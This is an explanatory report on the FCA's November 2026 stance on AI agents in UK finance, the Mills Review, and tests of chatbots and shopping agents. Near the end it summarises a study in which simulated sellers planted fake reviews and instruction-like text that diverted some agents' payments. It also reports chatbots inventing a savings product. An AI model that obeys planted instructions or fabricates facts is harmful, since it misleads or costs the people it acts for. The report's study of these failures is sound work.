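# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's November 2026 approach to AI agents in financial services

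## What the FCA regulates and what AI agents can do with money

On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a web page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It covers AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning steps and taking actions, such as making a payment, as well as answering questions. The FCA warned that a company may need its permission to operate if the company's agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). This applies even if the company calls itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Banks and other firms that already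 have permission remain responsible for the agents they use, including those they buy from other companies.

### Who decides what needs a licence

The main statute, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, bars anyone without permission from certain kinds of financial business. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, decides which kinds and lists them in an order under the Act, the Regulated Activities Order of 2001, which it amends from time to time. The FCA decides who gets permission, writes detailed rules for the firms that have it, supervises those firms, and pursues companies that break the rules or operate without permission. The FCA says in *Our perimeter* that it regulates the conduct of nearly 45,000 firms.

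The perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need this permission and those that do not. The permission is called authorisation, though many people call it a licence. For banks and insurers, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, grants it with the FCA's consent. The Treasury's order sets most of the boundary, and other legislation adds to it, as the FCA explained in its *Perimeter report 2018/19*.

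The FCA cannot change the perimeter, but it can report on gaps and ask for changes. Its chief executive meets a Treasury minister once a year to discuss them, and HM Treasury (2025) published a record of the fourth meeting, held on 24 March 2025. Additions to the list of regulated activities include buy-now-pay-later credit and seven cryptoasset activities, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2026) summary of that year's perimeter report. In the same report, the FCA asked for new payments legislation, partly because of payments by AI agents. Until ministers and Parliament act on such a request, the FCA can only tell companies how it interprets the current perimeter, as it does on its November page.

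### The general prohibition

The central rule is the "general prohibition" in section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. No one may carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom, or claim to be doing so, unless they are authorised or exempt. A company can be exempt, for example, if it works as the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, which is then responsible for it.

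The rule applies only to activity "by way of business". Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, explains this as continuous activity for commercial purposes. The activity must also involve a product on the statutory list, so the same act can need authorisation for one product and not for another. Neither test depends on the technology used. A "person" here can be a company but not a piece of software, so the duty to get authorisation falls on a company behind the agent. This is usually the provider, the company that offers the agent to users, whether or not it built the underlying model.

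Breaking the general prohibition is a crime. The FCA's guidance in *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities* gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison and an unlimited fine. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, agreements that a company makes in the course of unlawful business may also be unenforceable, so it could be unable to hold customers to their contracts. Even an authorised firm must keep to the activities for which it has permission, under section 20 of the Act.

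The FCA also runs a separate licensing regime for payment services, under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. This regime covers a different list of activities, so a company whose agent never handles investments or loans may still need a payments licence. A company with a broader product may need permission under both regimes.

### What comes with authorisation

An authorised firm has continuing obligations. The FCA's Consumer Duty rules require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing foreseeable harm. Firms must design products that meet their customers' needs and give fair value, communicate so that customers can make informed decisions, and support them after the sale.

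The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for defined areas of an authorised firm. The firm asks the FCA to approve each executive and sets out their responsibilities in a formal document. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, that executive must have taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The regime does not cover payment and e-money firms. Lewis Silkin noted that the FCA wants to include them, but for now, if a company with only a payments licence offers an agent that moves money, no executive is accountable for it in this way.

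A provider outside the perimeter owes its users neither set of duties, but it must still follow general consumer law. Mills reports that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. By itself it can describe a bank transfer but not make one. Developers turn it into an agent by building software around it.

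The user gives the model a goal, and the model breaks it into smaller tasks. It carries these out with tools, which are operations the developer allows it to request, such as "look up an interest rate" or "send a payment". When the model outputs a request in the right format, the surrounding software performs the operation and returns the result as text. The model then uses that result to produce the next step. A memory, which may be just a file of notes, stores the user's preferences and a record of what has happened so far. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, fails, or stops to ask the user something.

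*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), uses this loop of planning and acting to distinguish agents from assistants. The FCA works with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators through the DRCF, but the paper does not set policy. Under its definition, a chatbot that looks up today's savings rates is not an agent because it only retrieves information. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the Competition and Markets Authority (2026) also distinguishes agents from older automation, which follows fixed rules. A standing order moves money every month without a fresh instruction, but always the same sum on the same day, whereas an agent can judge whether to act, wait or ask.

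Mills complains that many products companies call "agentic" are old rules-based workflows with little autonomy, so the label is a poor guide to a product's legal position. He says a system's regulatory significance depends on what it has permission to do, how much it decides for itself, and where a human has to approve its actions.

Tools also change the consequences of a language model's mistakes. Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound right. Someone who reads one in a chatbot's answer can check it before acting on it, but an agent may send a payment using a false account number before anyone checks it.

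In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority found that the AI agents consumers encountered were mostly narrow ones, such as customer service systems and early shopping agents that asked for confirmation before acting. Stan reported that by November the FCA was talking to companies that planned to offer personal AI agents in the UK. These agents act for an individual consumer across other companies' services, and managing savings is one of their more obvious uses.

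### One request, from explanation to transfer

Mills puts the money in low-interest UK accounts at £300 billion. Suppose a saver has £10,000 in an account that pays 1% a year while another bank offers 4%. Moving the money would earn an extra £300 a year before tax. The saver has been putting off comparing accounts, applying for one, proving their identity and making the transfer. Instead of doing this themselves, they open an AI app and type, "move my savings to a better account".

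If the app is only a chatbot, it cannot do this. It explains the difference between easy-access and fixed-term accounts, may list some current rates, and leaves the rest to the saver. Most of that is plain information. But the app might also tell the saver which account to choose. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, so whether the app needs a licence depends on whether its answer counts as advice and whether cash savings accounts are a product for which advice needs a licence. If the bank at the top of the list has paid for its place, the answer may also be a financial promotion, meaning an invitation or inducement, made in the course of business, to engage in investment activity or certain other financial activity.

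Now suppose the saver connects the old account to the app, which becomes an assistant that reads account data. It finds the balance, the 1% rate and a £2,000 withdrawal last summer, so it recommends an easy-access account over a fixed-term one that pays slightly more. The provider is now gathering data from an account at another company. If that account counts as a payment account, which is itself a legal question, the provider may be running an account information service, one of the activities in the payments regime. The recommendation also now rests on the saver's own finances, which makes the question about advice harder to dismiss.

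The saver could instead have uploaded a bank statement, which would give the app much the same information without a connection to the bank. In a survey of 5,026 consumers for Mills, one in five of those who used AI for personal finance said they had given it personal data or documents of this sort. It is not obvious that connecting to the bank and uploading a statement should have the same legal result. No money has moved at this point, but Mills identifies this stage, where the AI recommends and the human decides, as the first to put real pressure on the perimeter.

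An agent goes on to pick the account, fill in the application, submit the identity documents, accept the new bank's terms and order the transfer of £10,000. Choosing the account and applying for it might count as arranging a deal on the saver's behalf. Accepting the terms raises a question of contract, since the saver may never have seen them. Ordering the transfer might be payment initiation, a regulated service that orders a payment from a customer's account at another provider. The old bank may have to apply strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. It is unclear what this check proves when software gives the instruction.

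The saver experiences all of this as one conversation in one app. The FCA was referring to this kind of situation when it said that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The provider can lose track of the boundary too, because an app that only presents information at launch may later gain functions that bring it within the regulatory perimeter (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026).

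The timing of the saver's consent also matters. The agent may prepare a transfer and wait for the saver's approval before moving the money. On the five-step scale of autonomy that Mills uses, this makes the human an "approver", the fourth step. At the fifth step, the human is an "observer", who sets limits in advance and reviews the results afterwards. For example, the saver might tell the agent to keep the money at the best rate it can find and never lock it up for more than a year. An instruction given in January then has to serve as consent for a transfer in September that the saver learns about only afterwards. The FCA's guidance for consumers mentions both arrangements, according to Business Quarter. Mills doubts that consent given once will always be enough for an agent that keeps acting.

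The agent might also send the £10,000 to a fraudster posing as a bank, or lock it into an account the saver cannot use. The saver, the provider and the banks would each have some reason to say that somebody else should bear the loss. In *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the law firm Freshfields infers from Mills's review that a regulated firm that cannot tell who is responsible for losses caused by an outside agent will probably ask a human to confirm every step of the transaction. That would leave the saver doing much of the work.

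## From relying on existing rules to the Mills Review, December 2025 to September 2026

In late 2025, when British banks were preparing to try AI agents, the FCA had no rules specifically for AI and did not plan to write any. It applied its existing rules and helped firms test their systems. In the following months, MPs questioned whether this was enough, and Mills, an executive director of the FCA, studied whether the approach could last until 2030 and beyond.

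### No separate rules for AI

The FCA's approach to AI relies on outcomes-based rules, which state the result a firm must achieve and let the firm choose the method. For example, the Consumer Duty applies in the same way whether a member of staff or a language model misleads a bank's customers about a fee.

The FCA's main reason for not writing AI rules is that existing frameworks already "mitigate many of the risks associated with AI", as Mills wrote in the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), the paper that opened his review. The FCA also has a legal objective to support the UK's growth and international competitiveness, and it sees AI as a way to do that. More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI by January 2026.

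The FCA also offers practical help through its AI Lab. The lab's Supercharged Sandbox, which the chipmaker Nvidia supports, gives firms data and computing power to build and try out systems. AI Live Testing lets firms that are closer to using a system in the market test it with the FCA's support. The FCA has added an Agentic Academy to the lab. Separately, the FCA and the Bank of England run an AI Consortium, where financial firms and technology companies discuss shared problems.

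### The first warnings about agents

In December 2025 the FCA commented on the banks' planned trials and warned that agents brought new risks, mainly because they can act quickly. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, also raised the subject of agents in its response to a DRCF call for views.

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, was more critical. In January 2026 it accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and said it was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm is accountable for harm.

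The committee's criticism cannot have prompted the Mills Review, because Mills had started work in late 2025, before the committee reported. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) nevertheless presented the review as following that criticism.

On 31 March 2026 the DRCF published its foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, which sorted AI systems into five levels of autonomy: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. These names describe the AI's role, while Mills's five levels describe the human's, so some words appear in both scales with different meanings. For example, "operator" is the DRCF's term for an AI system at the middle level, but Mills's term for a person who uses AI as a simple tool, at the lowest level.

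The DRCF also identified problems of accountability. An agent's payment may depend on one company's model, another company's app and a consumer's vague instruction, so if the payment goes wrong, it can be hard to work out which of them caused it.

### Why the FCA's chief executive doubts that rules can keep up

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, defended the approach at an event held by the trade body techUK on 24 June 2026. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) argued that technology now moves much faster than the usual ways of regulating it. "Legislation will never keep up," he said. He accepted that some areas would still need detailed rules, though he did not say which, but thought traditional rule-making would no longer work in others.

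Rathi's example was buy-now-pay-later credit, which took about six years to come within the regulatory perimeter. He said that the FCA did not wait six years to intervene. The delay still left borrowers without the full protections of regulated credit in the meantime.

Rathi wants the FCA to do more "stewardship", meaning helping firms through technological change and working with them to understand new risks. He expects the FCA to use its market-wide powers, such as those under competition law, regularly, not just in exceptional cases. It is also exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in its search for market abuse, where it handles a billion rows of data a day.

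One objection is that this approach leaves firms uncertain. Suppose an executive at a bank has to approve an agent that handles customers' complaints. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the executive is expected to take "reasonable steps", but cannot look up how much testing is enough or how often a person should check the agent's decisions. A cautious bank might drop the project, and a less cautious one might test too little.

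The 140 written responses to Mills's review support a version of this objection. Mills reports that respondents wanted the FCA to explain how the existing rules apply to AI. They did not ask for a different system, and no firm argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime. Many firms also said they expected to answer for the results of AI models even though they had little knowledge of how the models work and little control over them, because other companies supply them.

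The FCA replied that it would publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. It said it had asked firms what was working, what was difficult and where they needed more clarity. Rathi argued that the regulator could not design its approach first and consult later, because people in the industry best understand many of the obstacles.

Examples are quicker to revise than rules, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But a firm whose system resembles none of them still has to guess how the rules apply. Good practice for authorised firms is also of limited use to a technology company trying to work out whether it needs authorisation.

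### How Mills carried out the review

The FCA's board asked Mills to study how AI could change retail (consumer) financial services by 2030 and beyond. He opened the review on 27 January 2026 with a paper that asked for views on the technology, markets and firms, consumers, and regulation. The review covered wholesale markets and effects on employment only where they affected retail markets. The paper said it would be "premature" to recommend major changes to regulation or law, so Mills began with a strong presumption in favour of the existing system.

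The consultation closed on 24 February. The review also drew on focus groups, a consumer survey and a comparison with other countries, according to the FCA's summary page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). The final report came out on 6 July.

The survey, which Yonder Consulting ran online in April, suggests that most people do not yet use AI to manage money. Among those who did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or paying bills, 16% used AI to help. When the researchers described possible future products, 20% of all respondents said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set. Only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which many such products would need. Between a quarter and a third were consistently negative about the products.

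The FCA said the 20% was equivalent to 11 million UK adults. The figure measures interest in products that most respondents had never used, so it is weak evidence of how many people will let an agent manage their finances. People may become more willing after seeing an agent work, or less willing after hearing about a costly mistake.

### What Mills expects to change by 2030

Mills predicts four shifts. In the first, AI would spread within financial firms from separate tasks to almost every function, including lending decisions, insurance claims and compliance. He cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level. More than half of the respondents were piloting or using agents, mostly for limited tasks and under human supervision.

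The second shift Mills expects is that consumers will delegate more of their finances to agents that compare products, switch providers and manage money continuously. This could help the many people who never get advice, since only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. It could also let firms set individual prices that customers cannot understand or compare.

The third shift is in competition. If people choose products through an AI app, the company that controls the app can influence which products they see and in what order. Banks could lose their direct relationship with customers while depending on a few suppliers of AI models. Respondents disagreed about the overall effect. Some thought AI would make it cheaper to start a financial company, while others thought large firms would keep their advantages in data and capital.

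The fourth shift is in fraud and cyberattacks, which Mills expects to become faster, cheaper and more convincing. By 2030, some fraud may take place between AI agents, with no person to notice anything odd. Banks can also use AI for defence, but they will have to adapt as quickly as the attackers.

Mills is also concerned about the effects of many people using similar agents. One saver moving £10,000 to a better account has no effect on the market, but if millions of agents did the same whenever rates changed, money could move between banks continuously. Savers might earn more, but banks that rely on customers leaving money in low-interest accounts would lose a cheap and stable source of funds. Some respondents also thought that more active switching could affect how firms fund themselves. Mills presents this as a theoretical possibility that depends on wide adoption.

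### Why taking action matters more than giving answers

Mills mainly argues that AI matters more to finance once it acts instead of only helping people act. An employee can disagree with a model's summary of a loan application, but an agent that refuses the loan affects the customer immediately. The questions then shift from whether the AI is accurate to harder ones about who agreed to the action, who is accountable and how the customer gets compensation.

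Mills expects agents to work for longer without help. He cites the research group METR, which measures software tasks by how long they would take a person. The length of task that AI can complete with about a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. These figures are better evidence of a trend than of readiness for finance, because a bank could not use an agent that got half its payments wrong, and moving money is different from writing software.

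He recommends matching human control to the risk of the action. A firm might let an agent carry out routine tasks that are easy to reverse, but require a person's approval for tasks that involve a lot of money or seriously affect a customer. He also warns that reviewers who have hundreds of cases, or lack the right information, may just accept whatever the AI proposes.

Mills then assessed how well existing regulation would work as AI became more autonomous. The table below gives his conclusions for the three highest levels of autonomy. Operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running during disruptions.

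| Area of regulation | AI recommends, human decides | AI prepares, human approves | AI acts within limits, human monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Activity may escape the advice rules |
| Perimeter | Early pressure | Under pressure | May no longer fit the market |
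| Operational resilience | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Failures may spread across the system |

These are his judgements, not measurements. They suggest that the rules on how authorised firms behave remain adequate until AI starts to act. The regulatory perimeter becomes harder to apply sooner, because a chatbot can influence people's decisions without carrying out a transaction.

### The perimeter and the FCA's powers

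Mills thinks basing the perimeter on activities is still broadly right. He is concerned about general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which may affect people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. People disagree about whether some of these tools already give regulated advice. Authorised firms complained to him that they could not offer similarly personal help, while AI companies without the same obligations could.

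He therefore recommended that the FCA consider a review of these tools within three to six months. The review would examine how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and any harm that results. Lawyers would look at how the current tests apply to a long conversation with an AI system, including the test of whether a company acts "by way of business". The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

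Reactions to this recommendation differed in emphasis. Stanciuc (2026), in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, focused on the possibility that the models themselves need regulating. Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, saw a significant move away from a hands-off approach. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright was more cautious, saying that Mills was "not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech" (quoted in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*). Herbst's reading fits the recommendation better, since the recommendation could lead to no change.

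After the review, Mills wants the FCA to monitor the market and step in gradually, based on evidence of harm to consumers, distorted competition or companies exploiting gaps in the rules. This avoids burdening useful products because of harms that may never happen. He had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, which is a reason for patience. But waiting for evidence of harm means some people will lose money first. Consumer groups told him people had already made poor financial decisions after relying on wrong or incomplete information from AI.

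In the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA consider seeking more power under three existing laws:

- The critical third parties regime lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The FCA and the Bank of England then oversee the services that those suppliers provide to financial firms. Mills wants the FCA's powers to reach beyond risks to the whole system.
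- The Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without making every company that does it get full authorisation. At present the FCA can recommend this to the Treasury. Mills wants it to have direct powers.
- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gives powers over digital companies and consumer protection to the Competition and Markets Authority. Mills wants the FCA and other sector regulators to have direct powers under it too.

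The perimeter review and any new guidance would not need a change in the law. The new powers would depend on the government and in some cases Parliament, so they could face the delays that Rathi described.

### Accountability inside firms

Mills wants to keep the Senior Managers Regime. A company racing its competitors to adopt AI may treat a possible fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive who is personally accountable has a stronger reason to object.

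When an agent makes most of the decisions, the executive remains accountable but may not be able to explain why the agent treated one customer differently from another. A supplier may update the model, or its performance may get worse as products and customers' behaviour change. Testing it once, before launch, would not catch either change. Mills sees a possible gap between what an AI system does and what any responsible person can really control. He says better testing tools, or models that are easier to explain, could narrow it.

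Accountability cannot pass to the agent. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one.

The Consumer Duty has a similar problem. It expects firms to help customers make informed decisions, but an agent might make thousands of small decisions that the customer never sees, so harm could build up before anybody notices.

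Mills recommended that the FCA consider explaining how both sets of rules apply to more autonomous systems, including what counts as "reasonable steps" and what evidence of good outcomes a firm should keep. He also proposed that firms test AI systems while they are in use, detect when a system goes beyond its limits and show how they responded. These proposals would address much of the uncertainty firms complained about, but only if the FCA's guidance is more specific than the rules it explains.

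### A framework for agents, and other recommendations

Mills also proposed that the FCA consider leading work on a "trusted framework" for AI agents. A bank may now have no reliable way to tell whether an agent represents a customer or what the customer has allowed it to do. Under the framework, an agent would carry a mandate that other companies could check. The saver with £10,000 might permit an agent to move that sum between UK savings accounts, forbid it to lock the money up for more than a year, and keep the right to cancel the permission at any time. A bank could check those limits before acting on the agent's request.

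Mills considered several ways to develop these standards, including a separate protocol for agents, an international agreement and a project with other UK regulators. He preferred to build them into Open Finance, a programme to let consumers share data from savings, investments, pensions and insurance as they already can with bank accounts. That would cover more than payments and could reach many firms. The main drawback is that agents may be in wide use before Open Finance is ready. He accepted that the FCA could also start with a separate protocol.

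Some of Mills's other recommendations concern the regulators' own abilities. He recommended that the FCA work more closely with other authorities in the UK and abroad, and consider a joint plan for AI incidents. If several banks use the same model and it fails, no single bank can solve the problem. He also recommended expanding the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models itself instead of relying on what firms and developers tell it, but he did not want the lab to certify them.

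He also recommended that the FCA use agents in its own supervision, for example to check firms' submissions and look for patterns across the market. The agents could prepare an action for a supervisor to approve, but should not act alone. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, firms would also move from periodic reports towards supplying data continuously. That could reveal harm sooner, though Mills acknowledged that small firms might need simpler systems and more time.

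His last recommendation is a free AI service, designed in the public interest, to give people reliable financial information and guidance. He fears that without it, the best help may go to those who can pay for the best models. He suggests that the FCA bring together government, consumer groups and firms to work out who would run and fund it.

### What the FCA accepted

Mills worded all seven recommendations as things for the FCA to "consider", and wrote that decisions on them were for its board and executives. He led the review as an FCA executive director, but the FCA did not adopt his proposals as policy by publishing them.

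The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said the recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing. Alder also defended the existing approach, calling reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime "critical" to keeping pace with change. In that response, the FCA did not accept any individual recommendation, commit to a perimeter review or ask for new powers. Its only firm promise about guidance was the publication on good and poor practice that Rathi had already announced in June.

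Some readers of the report treated its proposals as decisions. The law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the FCA "will review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months". International Adviser reported that John Allan of the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, welcomed the FCA's "commitment" to secure the perimeter and expand the AI Lab. Neither the report nor the FCA's response contained such a commitment.

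The FCA has publicly adopted a plan close to one of the recommendations. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA says it intends to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision and to intervene sooner when it finds a problem. The plan concerns the FCA's own work and does not change who needs authorisation. On Mills's timetable, the perimeter review would finish between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

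## What tests show about AI systems that advise on money or spend it

Consumer groups told Mills that people had made poor financial decisions after relying on AI. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how often chatbots get money questions wrong and what can go wrong when an agent buys things. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and none of the tests let an agent move money between real bank accounts.

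### Chatbots and money questions

The consumer group Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025 and published the results that November. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that researchers asked the tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Experts at Which? marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the experts marked 228 answers in total.

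One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", a deliberate mistake, since people can put no more than £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. When the researchers asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity mentioned the free government tool but also linked to companies known for charging high fees. According to a Which? press release, 17% of people surveyed for the same investigation said they relied on AI for financial advice.

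Which? published a second test in 2026, after Mills had reported. It put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools and marked the answers in a similar way to the first test, adding honesty as a criterion. The table shows the results beside the 2025 scores, which TechRound reported.

| Tool | 2025: 40 questions on four topics | 2026: 15 money questions | 2026: accuracy only |
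|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

The questions in 2026 were different, so the lower scores do not show that the tools got worse. Gemini's 67% for accuracy is an average of the marks that researchers gave, not the share of its statements that were true.

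The question most relevant to the saver with £10,000 was which savings accounts had the best rates. ChatGPT named a product that did not exist, Copilot gave wrong rates, and the other three tools did not find the best rates. Copilot and AI Overviews also gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Some answers followed US practice unless the question mentioned the UK. The tools did better on simple questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth.

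Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. That is a good reason to ignore small differences between the tools, but citing a savings account that does not exist is an error regardless of the sample size. OpenAI said it got different results in its own tests with web search switched on. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, points out that they can also answer the same request differently each time. Which? did not put the same questions to human advisers, so its scores do not show whether people would get better answers elsewhere.

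### How often newer models guess

Which? did not name the models that produced the answers. In its replies, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models have more knowledge, but some still guess when they lack a fact.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The rate is a percentage of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

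These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model fails on 20 questions out of 100, a rate of 59% means about 12 wrong answers and eight "I don't know" responses. The test does not measure financial advice, and a chatbot that searches the web may avoid some of these mistakes. But the large differences between leading models suggest that a provider's choice of model matters a lot for an agent that acts on its own answers.

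Newer models also do much better at some kinds of financial work than at others. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 84.2% on long professional tasks in investment banking, law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page. On τ³-Banking, a set of 97 customer-support tasks at a bank, the best models from late 2026 score only about 60%. The two scores are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a model capable of an analyst's work can also handle a customer's account.

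### How agents choose between products

Chatbots were weak at shopping tasks in late 2025. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested ten models on 400 everyday tasks, and the best scored 56.1% overall. Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.4% on food tasks but 28.1% on shopping. One reason was that models made claims their sources did not support or gave links that did not work. Mercor (2025), which built the test, found that GPT-5.1 failed 29% of the checks for these problems and Gemini 3 Pro failed 62%.

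*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose products. The agent picked one of eight products displayed in two rows of four. The tests covered eight product categories, ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models.

In some tests, the listings were identical except that one was cheaper, so the agent had one right choice. With a 1% discount, such as 50p off a £50 purchase, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. Mistakes were much rarer with a 10% discount.

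In the main experiment, the researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice, which gives each product a score that adds up the effects of its features. A product's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of its score. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies a product's odds by about 2.9. The label would raise a 10% chance of selection to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower the same 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the AI model.

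A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often if it was placed in the middle of the top row rather than the bottom right corner. When the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which also remained when they received a plain list instead of a web page.

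The researchers also asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points.

The agents in this study knew nothing about the customer and could not open a product's own page. The study also had no human comparison group, and people favour products at the top of a page too. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared agents with data on real shoppers, using five models and 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people did, and ranking had less effect on which products they looked at. They tended to overlook listings in the middle, but more reasoning effort reduced this tendency in every model that showed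 it. Reasoning costs money, so a provider that economises on it may give its customers worse choices.

### When agents deal with sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent looked for something specific, such as a restaurant with a particular dish and outdoor seating. It searched for businesses, messaged their agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models.

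The researchers measured each customer's gain as the value of the purchase minus its price. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, a customer ordering food with an average price of $10 would gain $10 by paying $10 for a meal that met every requirement, but would lose $10 if the meal came without the outdoor seating they wanted.

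When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with more options. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it could do.

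The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though in GPT-4.1's best case it was 4.5-fold. Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but the customer loses out when a later one is better. It also gives businesses more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices. Such an agent might move the saver's £10,000 to the bank that answers first, even if another pays more interest.

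The study found less bias from the order of search results than Allouah and colleagues did. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their order in the list. Three options are easier to compare than eight, and these agents could also ask the businesses questions. Position bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text written to look like instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and some attacks diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist these tricks, but real fraudsters, unlike the simulated businesses,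 can learn from failure and keep trying until something works.

### What consumers could gain

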